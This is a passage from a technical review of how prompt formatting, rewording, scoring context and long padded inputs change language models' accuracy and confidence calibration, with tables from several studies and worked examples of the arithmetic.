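| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary prompting | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Majority vote | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary prompting | 62.4% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Majority vote | 62.5% | 1.8 |

The larger models were far less sensitive, though their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. Unlike averaging, it did not lower accuracy, because one bad format gets only one vote. Suppose there are two possible answers, and four formats give the right one a probability of 0.6 while a fifth gives it 0.05. The average is 0.49, so averaging selects the wrong answer, while voting selects the right one by four votes to one. Voting requires running the model several times for every question.

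A small spread does not necessarily mean that any format is better than another. Suppose ten formats are equally good overall, but for any two of them, one gives a right answer and the other a wrong one on 5% of questions. With 1,000 questions, the best and worst would still differ by about 1.5 points by chance. The 1.8-point spread left after voting is therefore close to the smallest spread this kind of test can measure.

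### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 date from early 2025. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which tested more recent models, reports that the stronger ones were robust to surface changes that kept the meaning the same. The weaknesses all the models shared were conflicting instructions and questions with impossible premises, both of which concern content.

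In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors still cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points in its reasoning mode, 1.6 times the drop with reasoning turned off. Filler text had little effect on the models tested. But typing errors can also damage the content, so this result is weaker evidence about form than a result from changing a colon would be.

The best models of late 2026 are not completely consistent. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

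This drop mixes the effect of form with chance. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four attempts in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%, so most of the gap could arise even if the variants made no difference. The variants also differ in more than form. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that some change the objects or the layout. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which have little to do with a prompt's punctuation. Asking the identical question four times and comparing the result with four rewordings would separate the effect of form from chance.

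### Rigid scoring

Some of the sensitivity measured in the smaller models may come from the scoring. If a program accepts only the word "yes", it marks "Yes, garden is the longest" wrong, although a person would accept it. A format that makes the model give longer answers then appears to make it less accurate.

Seleznyov and colleagues' results show that the measured effect of format depends heavily on how a model's answer is read. They first had each model write its answer and required an exact match after minor clean-up. They then took whichever permitted answer had the highest probability instead. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities. They conclude that writing answers makes models more sensitive to format, but strict matching could explain much of the difference.

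Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the objection in general form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared rigid scoring with a language model that judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rigid scoring gave Gemma 2 an accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The lower figure is what guessing would achieve with four options. With the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5. (Hua and colleagues also give 17 points as the range of the judged accuracies. That cannot be right, because 12 values with such a range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

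Comparing the probabilities of the options was the rigid method in this test, but it was the stable method for Seleznyov and colleagues. Their prompts included two solved examples, which may explain the difference because they showed the model what an answer should look like. In both cases, problems arise when the scoring is designed for one form of answer and the model tends to give another. A sufficiently flexible scoring program can avoid this. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

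A more lenient judge removes only part of the effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.15 to only 0.50. Language models can also be biased and inconsistent judges, according to evidence cited in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026).

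The best evidence on how much of the formatting effect remains comes from human grading. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each benchmark, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had human annotators mark them. The annotators gave the same mark under every template for 73% of the questions overall, 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA Diamond. The researchers take this as a sign that templates have minimal impact, but for the other 27% of the questions, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. Little of this variation comes from random sampling, because the models always produced their most likely next token.

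Both readings are right, but one concerns the benchmark score and the other concerns individual questions. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed between templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others, yet the verdict changed on 14% of the sampled questions. A person who asks one question in one format gets no such offset, so it matters to them whether the model's confidence indicates that the answer depends on the wording.

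A model can fail by answering a reworded prompt in the wrong form. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 requests, each with five rewordings. Some requests called for only a label or a single choice. When these were reworded, only about 22% of the replies contained the right label anywhere in the text. About 78% were not among the permitted answers, and were often conversational prose instead.

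A human reader might recover the right answer from some of that prose, so the 78% is not an ordinary error rate. But a program that sorts emails by the label a model returns cannot use a paragraph. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) makes this distinction by reporting two ranges across formats, one for accuracy and one for the share of replies that a program can parse. In its 140,000 replies, sensitivity to format differed sharply between four models.

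Tests that reword a question, rather than reformatting it, have a further weakness because the rewording can change the meaning. *FormInv* audited one type of automatically generated paraphrase, which varied the connecting words in mathematical statements, and found that 47% had changed the meaning. Removing four faulty paraphrase groups out of 129 from an older benchmark moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A smaller effect remains after better controls. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza enforced the output format and cleaned the paraphrases, and two models with 7 billion parameters still lost accuracy. Some of that loss may occur because the models remember the original questions, and a paraphrase makes that memory less useful.

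### A confidence threshold under a new template

Most of these studies measured accuracy, but their results also bear on calibration, because a model whose accuracy changes with format can stay calibrated only if its confidence changes with its accuracy. Suppose a model has the same average confidence in two formats, but its accuracy differs by 16 points between them, like the average spread for Llama 3.1 8B. In at least one format, its average confidence then differs from its accuracy by at least 8 points, so its expected calibration error (ECE) there is at least 0.08.

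Salem and colleagues tested a confidence threshold with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge. They allowed at most 10% of the answers it gave to be wrong. This limit excludes questions on which the system abstains, so it is stricter than a limit on errors over all questions. They set the threshold on a default template, then switched to formal academic phrasing or to a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

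| Template | Threshold set on | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal | Default | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning | Default | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The threshold kept the error rate within the limit under formal wording, and recalibrating it on formal examples changed nothing. Under the reasoning template, the error rate was twice the limit. Recalibration reduced it to 6.7%, but the system then answered barely a third of the questions. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 113 fewer wrong answers and about 201 fewer right ones.

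Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to more spread-out probabilities under the reasoning template. This explains why the system answered fewer questions, but not why its error rate rose, since lower confidence alone would make it more cautious. For the error rate to rise, answers with the same score must have become less reliable. Recalibration also failed to restore the original share of questions answered, as a new threshold would have done if the template had merely lowered every score and kept the answers and their order. Either the model answered less accurately, or its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

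One possible cause is that the system computes its score from the probabilities of the answer options. When a prompt asks the model to reason first, the model may not be about to name an option, in which case those probabilities are measured before it has reached an answer.

The reasoning template changes more than the prompt's form, because it also asks the model to do extra work before answering. The threshold's failure under that template is therefore weak evidence about formatting. The formal template is a closer match to a structural shift, and the threshold still held under it. However, this is a single result from one model and one set of questions, and the wording of an instruction can vary in many other ways.

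Recalibration takes fairly little work if someone knows that the template has changed. The procedure requires 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 28 correct answers in a row would still be 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, so at least 29 labelled examples are needed even if the model makes no errors. A few hundred are more realistic. A company can collect them for each template if it writes its own prompts, but it cannot list the formats in advance if its users write them.

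### Confidence from several wordings

Another approach is to vary the prompt when measuring confidence. Self-consistency normally draws all its samples from one prompt. If the wording of that prompt biases the model towards a wrong answer, every sample has the same bias, and their agreement looks like certainty.

Cox and colleagues, in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, sample over paraphrases instead. They treat a model's sensitivity to wording as a kind of generalisation error: the model has learned something about this string of words that does not carry over to other strings with the same meaning. The method rewrites the question several times, collects answers to each version and pools them. An answer's confidence is its share of the pool, which estimates

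p(answer) = (1/n) × Σ p(answer | wording i).

Suppose a model gives an answer with probability 0.95 under the original wording and 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35 under four paraphrases. Repeating the original prompt would suggest a confidence of about 0.95, while pooling all five wordings gives 0.64. Pooling lowers confidence only on questions where the answer depends on the wording. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because it makes the same adjustment to any two answers with the same original score. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, pooling improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

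The pooled answers also show how much of the uncertainty comes from wording. A standard method uses *entropy*, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. If the model in the example chooses between two answers, its entropy averages 0.73 bits within a single wording, and the pool's entropy is 0.94 bits. The difference, 0.22 bits before rounding, comes from the choice of wording and is about 23% of the total. Cox and colleagues refine this calculation to account for how similar the answers are in meaning, since two free-form answers can differ slightly without disagreeing.

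Pooling answers across paraphrases mostly corrects over-confidence. If a model is already under-confident, pooling can make it more so. Pooling also can't reveal an error that the model makes under every wording. If some paraphrases are faulty and ask a different question, the answers should differ, but pooling treats the difference as uncertainty and lowers confidence.

Changes of format largely avoid that last risk, because a new separator or line break rarely alters the meaning. The majority vote over formats also gives a vote share, which could serve as a confidence score without extra computation. If four of five formats agree, for example, the share is 0.8. Seleznyov and colleagues used the vote only to choose an answer, so the share's calibration still needs to be tested. With five formats, the share can take only a few values. Formats may also vary the model's answers less than paraphrases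 do, which would make the score too high on questions where the wording matters.

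## The same answer scored after different prompts

When researchers pool answers over several wordings, the answers change along with the prompts. Kim and Kang avoided this by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the *scoring context*, the text that precedes the answer when they read its token confidence. Changing the context moved token confidence a great deal and also changed which answers the model seemed most sure of. Xia and colleagues reworded instructions and found that most measures of confidence hardly moved. The results are compatible because the two teams changed different things and summarised the changes differently.

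### One answer in three contexts

Suppose researchers ask a model who was the first president of the United States, using a *confidence prompt*, which is a request for a short best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. The model answers "Washington". To score this answer in another context, the researchers add "Washington" to the end of a different text and read the probability the model assigns to those tokens, without having it generate anything new.

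| Context | Prompt | Text between the prompt and "Washington" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Question: Who was the first president of the United States? Answer:" | None |
| Answer slot | "Question: Who was the first president of the United States?" | "Answer:" |
| Guess slot | The confidence prompt, ending with the question | "Guess:" |

The first two contexts contain the same words. They differ in whether "Answer:" belongs to the user's message or to the start of the model's reply.

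Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. These are the averages for token confidence:

| Context | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Token confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones when the answers are scored after a bare question. It separates the same answers better when they are scored in the guess slot, where it outperforms stated confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.702.

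The average ECE is nearly identical in the first and last rows because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Token confidence was too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations and too high in the guess slot in all 20. An average confidence of 0.149 is much closer than 0.732 to the accuracy of a model that is right 30% of the time, but 0.732 is closer for a model that is right 70% of the time.

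The context can therefore determine whether stated or token confidence looks better calibrated, a question on which published studies disagree. After the bare question, the ECEs of the two measures differed by 0.304 on average. Scoring the same answer in the guess slot instead changed this difference by 0.287 on average, although stated confidence stayed the same. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which measure was better calibrated, and the statistical intervals supported all eight reversals. There were also eight supported reversals in which measure had the higher AUROC.

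Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen probability-based measures from twelve published comparisons. Only eleven of the measures had a stated context: six used prompts that didn't ask for confidence, and five used prompts that did. Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from this difference in prompts.

### Why rescaling does not restore the order

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, its rise in all 20 combinations means that right answers overtook wrong ones.

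A single temperature usually cannot produce or undo such a change. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, one temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the ranking of the items. A moderation service that sends its least confident decisions to a human would send the same ones before and after the correction.

With more than two options, however, changing the temperature can reverse which of two questions has the higher confidence, because confidence in the top option also depends on how the raw scores of the others are spread. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. The paper describes such reversals as rare, and there is no obvious reason for them to favour right answers.

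Kim and Kang also tested a more flexible correction, which can stretch or compress the scores in any way that keeps their order. They measured the result with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower Brier score is better. With a separate correction for each context, it was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the guess slot, so some of the difference remained.

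Corrections from one context did much worse when applied to the other. They raised the Brier score by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other, to about 0.32 in both. This is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by stating a confidence of 0.5 for every answer.

### The instruction and the position of the answer

The guess slot differs from the bare question in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Kim and Kang paired each of four prompts with each of the two markers, "Answer:" and "Guess:", and scored the same answers in all eight contexts.

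| Prompt | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean confidence, "Answer:" | Mean confidence, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Confidence prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the change comes from the instruction to give only a short guess. With "Answer:" as the marker, this instruction raises AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 and triples the average confidence. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply lowers AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.549. When the marker is "Guess:", asking for a probability raises confidence but has little effect on the ranking.

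The choice of baseline therefore matters even among prompts that never mention confidence. When the baseline is the short-guess instruction with "Answer:", moving to the guess slot changes ECE by only 0.113 and AUROC by only 0.050, and the intervals do not support any reversals.

A plausible explanation is that a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A chat model that is certain about Washington may still begin with "The first president was", which makes "Washington" an unlikely first word. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described a related problem: different ways to write the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. For a one-token answer, we can split its probability into two factors:

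p(answer) = p(the reply starts with a bare answer) × p(this answer, if it does)

Only the second factor concerns the choice between Washington and other presidents. Suppose the first factor is 0.1 and the second is 0.9 for this question, while for a harder question they are 0.4 and 0.5. When the questions are asked without further instructions, token confidence is 0.09 for this question and 0.20 for the harder one. An instruction to give only the answer brings the first factor close to 1 for both questions, so token confidence becomes about 0.9 for this question and 0.5 for the harder one.

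With lettered options, researchers can remove the first factor by dividing a letter's probability by the total for all valid letters. Free-text answers have no fixed list of valid options to total. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared ECE with and without this division for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The division changed ECE by 0.149 on average, or 0.114 when one consistent rule was used to identify the model's answer. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it.

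Other results from Kim and Kang fit this explanation fairly well. When every prompt showed lettered options and requested a letter, changing the context moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average, although one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, still had large shifts. In base models, which have had no training to reply as chat assistants, the ECE shift was about half as large and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. (This check is weaker because many base-model outputs ignored the requested format and had to be dropped.)

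Some of the jump comes from the design, because the models chose their answers in the guess slot, where those answers therefore have a high probability. As a check, the researchers instead scored answers that the models had given to the short-guess instruction. Mean confidence still rose from 0.157 after the bare question to 0.545 in the guess slot, and AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.730. About 40% of these answers were identical to the original ones, so the check is only partly independent, but the change in ranking doesn't seem to depend much on where the answers came from.

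The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before they answer, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unclear.

The bare question and the confidence prompt do not have quite the same content, because an instruction to reply briefly adds information about the task. But that instruction is no evidence about who was the first president. The chance that "Washington" is correct is the same after every prompt, so a score that people use to estimate that chance should not rise fivefold.

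### Ten rewordings and three new measures

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods and 11 models on four sets of factual questions. Their ten instructions include "Answer the question, give ONLY the answer" and "Answer the question as short as possible". For each question they calculated the standard deviation (SD) of the confidence scores across the rewordings that led to equivalent answers. *Robustness* summarises the result:

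robustness = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence across rewordings)

They also sampled ten answers to each question under a single prompt and grouped them by meaning. *Stability* has the same form as robustness, but uses the spread of confidence within the largest group, whose answers all mean the same thing:

stability = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence across equivalent answers)

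*Sensitivity* measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. Let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference in confidence between answers in group A and answers in group B. Then

sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|.

For example, if eight samples are "Washington" with a confidence of 0.9 and two are "Adams" with 0.4, sensitivity for that question is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the two confidences were swapped, so sensitivity measures how much confidence changes with the answer, but not whether it changes in the right direction. All three measures can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct.

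The table gives results for six of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Token confidence after Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
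| SAPLMA | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Platt scaling fits a scale and a shift to the scores using labelled examples. SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal state. SAPLMA uses the state at the last token of the answer, and P(IK) uses the state at the last token of the question. Across all ten methods and the two datasets in the main results, robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

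### Confidence that ignores the answer

P(IK) computes its score before the model writes anything, so every answer to a question receives the same confidence. Sensitivity is the only measure that shows this problem, and P(IK) scores zero on it. P(IK) still has good ECE, high robustness and perfect stability on SciQ, and it came first when Xia and colleagues averaged the methods' rankings over all the measures.

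The simulation in which a constant confidence of 0.5 had a perfect ECE also shows how this can happen. Another estimator in it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, equal to the question's chance of a right answer. Its ECE was 0.01, its AUROC 0.83 and its stability 1.00. The AUROC is high because right answers come more often from easy questions, where the estimator's confidence is higher. But it can do no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which a system must do to choose between candidate answers.

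Verbalized confidence comes close to this in practice. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) identifies models' failure to take their own answers into account as a primary cause of overconfidence in stated scores. Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied an answer and let the model write only the probability. A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs the two received the same score. On trivia questions, switching between two accepted forms of the correct answer changed confidence by more, 0.114. Models did state low confidence, about 0.18 on average, for answers borrowed from unrelated questions.

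Stated confidence changes with who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed the same proposed answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. When it appeared as the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average and P(True) was 0.158 higher. The paper proposes presenting answers as the user's, which lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) under all three methods tested.

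That improvement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the models rated all four options of each question. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and almost anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will lower ECE in such a test. The model can also tell from the placement who proposed the answer, so the content changes slightly too.

### Why the two results agree

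All ten of Xia and colleagues' instructions request an answer, and most require nothing else. They therefore resemble the lower three rows of Kim and Kang's table of prompts, where AUROC varies only between 0.71 and 0.76. The large jump in AUROC occurs between the first row, a bare question, and the second, and Xia and colleagues include no bare question.

The robustness measure would have reflected that jump. Average confidence rose by 0.583 from the bare question to the guess slot, and the SD of two scores is half the difference between them. On those two contexts alone, token confidence would have a robustness of at most 0.71, far below the 0.94 in the table.

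Leaving out the rewordings that changed the answer may also raise the scores. These made up 12% to 36% of all rewordings, depending on the dataset.

Even very unstable confidence also gets a fairly high robustness score. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its SD cannot exceed 0.5 and robustness cannot fall below 0.5. In one example, a model gave the same correct answer, the anode, under all ten rewordings, but P(True) was 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five. That is the most unstable result possible, and its robustness is still 0.5. An average of 0.95 could mean that confidence moves a little on every question, or that it flips between 0 and 1 on one question in ten and stays constant on the rest. The second case is much worse for someone who asks one of the questions where confidence flips.

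Confidence scores that barely move rate as robust even if they aren't useful. In the anode example, Platt scaling compressed token confidences from a range of 0.72 to 1.00 into one of 0.73 to 0.75. On SciQ as a whole, it raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 but left AUROC at 0.68, so confidence was no better at identifying right answers. This compression would not improve a measure of how often rewording changes which of two answers has the higher confidence.

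Small rewordings seem to have small effects on average. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested language models as judges of answers, using three equivalent requests for confidence. After recalibration, the Brier scores differed by 0.03 or less on average, but the share of replies without a usable confidence score ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%.

Larger changes to the confidence request have larger effects. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions, some with different numerical scales and some with phrases such as "highly likely", which they converted to numbers. The robustness of verbalized confidence was 0.913, compared with 0.986 when they reworded only the request for an answer. The average spread was therefore about six times as large, although converting phrases to numbers probably accounts for some of the difference.

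If a system abstains below a confidence threshold, it is sensible to set the threshold under the full prompt that the system will use, as Kim and Kang recommend. A threshold set under another prompt can lead to too many errors or too many abstentions, and it is hard to predict which. In tests by Salem and colleagues, the reasoning template that pushed Qwen3-4B's error rate to twice the 10% limit had the opposite effect on two other models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B had error rates well below the limit, at 4.3% and 4.8%, but abstained too often. With new thresholds, Llama answered 64.0% of the questions instead of 52.5%, and Gemma answered 46.0% instead of 35.4%.

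## The same task inside a longer input

A deployed system's prompt often contains much more than a question and an instruction. A coding assistant, for example, may still have thousands of lines of files and logs in its input when a user asks about something else. In experiments, such padding changes both a model's confidence and its refusals, although it should affect neither. The direction of the change depends on the model, the padding and how researchers calculate confidence.

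### Separating length from search

A longer input makes a task harder partly because the model has to find the relevant part. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this difficulty to see whether longer inputs still hurt performance. They split each problem into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

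With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. In another example, the prompt contained the evidence x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, then 25,000 spaces, then a question about the value of x3 = x2 + 46. The model worked out that x2 was 100, then concluded that it did not have the value of x2.

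The recitation test shows that a model can find the evidence when asked to, but not that it does so while solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore added a stricter control called masking, which hides the filler from the model but numbers the remaining tokens as if it were still there. With 30,000 masked tokens, two small open models lost between 7.9 and 50 points across four tasks. The researchers conclude that length alone does harm. (Commercial models, tested with spaces, mostly lost less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on arithmetic.)

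Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is not a fair test of length because it creates huge gaps in position that do not occur in training. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right at least 96% of the time when the filler was visible, whether it was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When Liu masked the same filler at the full length, accuracy was 48% to 54%.

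Blank space also affects accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same number of tokens of blank space. Both controls used by Du and colleagues therefore probably exaggerate how much length itself lowers accuracy. Liu did not test visible filler on these questions beyond 4,000 tokens, so longer filler might still impair reasoning.

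Other evidence suggests that the kind of padding matters. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant text lowers a model's score for the right answer, but the effect levels off after about 50 tokens. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of filler, placed before and after the task. Length did not generally limit performance, but some models did much worse when the filler was English text.

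### Competing statements

Liu explains the difference between fillers through *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. The shares add up to 1, and the share that goes to the evidence is

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s is the evidence's score and s_j are the scores of the other tokens. Suppose e^s is 100. A thousand neutral tokens that contribute 0.01 each add only 10 to the denominator, so the evidence keeps 91% of the attention. One near-copy of the evidence adds another 100 and reduces its share to 48%.

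Liu measured this share in 126,473 trials on five models. The logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2% to 8%. The largest losses came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

However, a contradictory sentence changes the content of an input as well as its length. If an input gives two codes for the river, the question no longer has a single answer, and even a careful reader would have to guess. In the shorter inputs, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one, roughly what guessing would produce. Most of the loss that Liu attributes to competition therefore comes from the change in content. Neutral text is the better test of a structural shift, and it had almost no effect on most of the models' accuracy when they only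 had to look something up.

### Shorter reasoning

Results on harder tasks are less reassuring. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five newer models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, presented either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The prompt labelled the plays as old data and marked where they ended.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, padded | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, padded |
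|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

This pair preserves content fairly strictly, since *Coriolanus* is irrelevant to solving an olympiad problem. Every model reasoned for less time and lost accuracy, although the drop for Gemini 3 Flash is only ten problems and could be chance. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas made almost no difference for the two models tested this way.

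The models mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer. On an easier set of problems, another model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without padding and 698 with it, while the reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. To test whether the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without padding and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of padding.

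Asking for more thorough reasoning helped only some models. Telling the models to use maximum effort raised Gemma 4's accuracy on padded inputs from 67.0% to 70.9% but lowered gpt-oss's from 64.0% to 61.8%. Training a smaller model on padded examples restored the length of its reasoning almost completely, but padding still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training.

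Removing the padding works better where it is possible. When the researchers told Gemma 4 to recheck its work on the padded input, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare left in and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the original 72.7%. Qwen3.5 recovered less, reaching 69.3%. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the model copying the right text, so it suits tasks where the evidence is easy to find.

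### More confidence in the same reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues also measured stated confidence. They took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a problem, again without its last 64 tokens, and asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct. They kept the reasoning the same and changed only the padding before it, much as Kim and Kang scored fixed answers after different prompts. The table shows how often the model chose the highest rating, "almost certain".

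| Where the reasoning came from | Rated without padding | Rated after 128 tokens | Rated after 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Padded problem | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Padding made the model more confident in the same reasoning. Without padding, the model was less confident in reasoning it had written for padded problems than in reasoning it had written for unpadded ones, which fits the finding that reasoning written for padded problems contains less checking. With padding, this difference nearly disappeared.

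Average confidence rose less than these percentages did, because the model almost always chose one of the top two ratings. If "highly likely" means 85% and "almost certain" means 95%, the midpoints of their ranges, average confidence rose by about 3 points in the first row and 4 in the second. When the model gave a number from 0 to 99, it mostly chose 98 or 99. Even with a small change in the average, a system that accepted only "almost certain" answers would accept 90% of those in the first row instead of 62%. The researchers did not measure calibration, but a rise in confidence together with a fall in accuracy would increase the ECE of an over-confident model.

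### Sums and averages

Padding changes some measures of confidence for purely arithmetical reasons. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) showed this in *U-Space* by asking Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?" The model first answered each question without reasoning. The researchers then asked it again, but filled the space for its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on), followed by the same answer. At every length, they checked that the model would still have chosen that answer.

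The padding therefore sits in the model's own reasoning, after the question, and not in the user's input. The measures responded in three ways:

| How the measure treats tokens | Examples | Confidence as padding grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | Summed log-probability, TokUR | Falls |
| Averages them | Mean log-probability, predictive entropy, Self-Certainty, DeepConf | Rises |
| Reads one position | Probability of the first token, A-cone | Changes little |

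To see why, define a token's *surprise* as the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose the answer has k tokens with a total surprise of S, and the researchers insert n tokens with a surprise of f each. Then

total surprise = S + nf

average surprise = (S + nf) / (k + n).

The total keeps growing with n, while the average approaches f. Counting is very predictable, so f is close to zero.

For example, suppose "white" is a one-token answer with a probability of 0.8, so that S is 0.22. Adding 1,000 tokens with a surprise of 0.001 each raises the total to 1.22, for a confidence of 0.29, and lowers the average to 0.0012, for a confidence of 0.999. The two measures now give very different results, even if the model is just as sure as before that snow is white. Scoring only the answer's tokens, as Kim and Kang do, removes this problem, although the padding may still change the answer's own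 probability.

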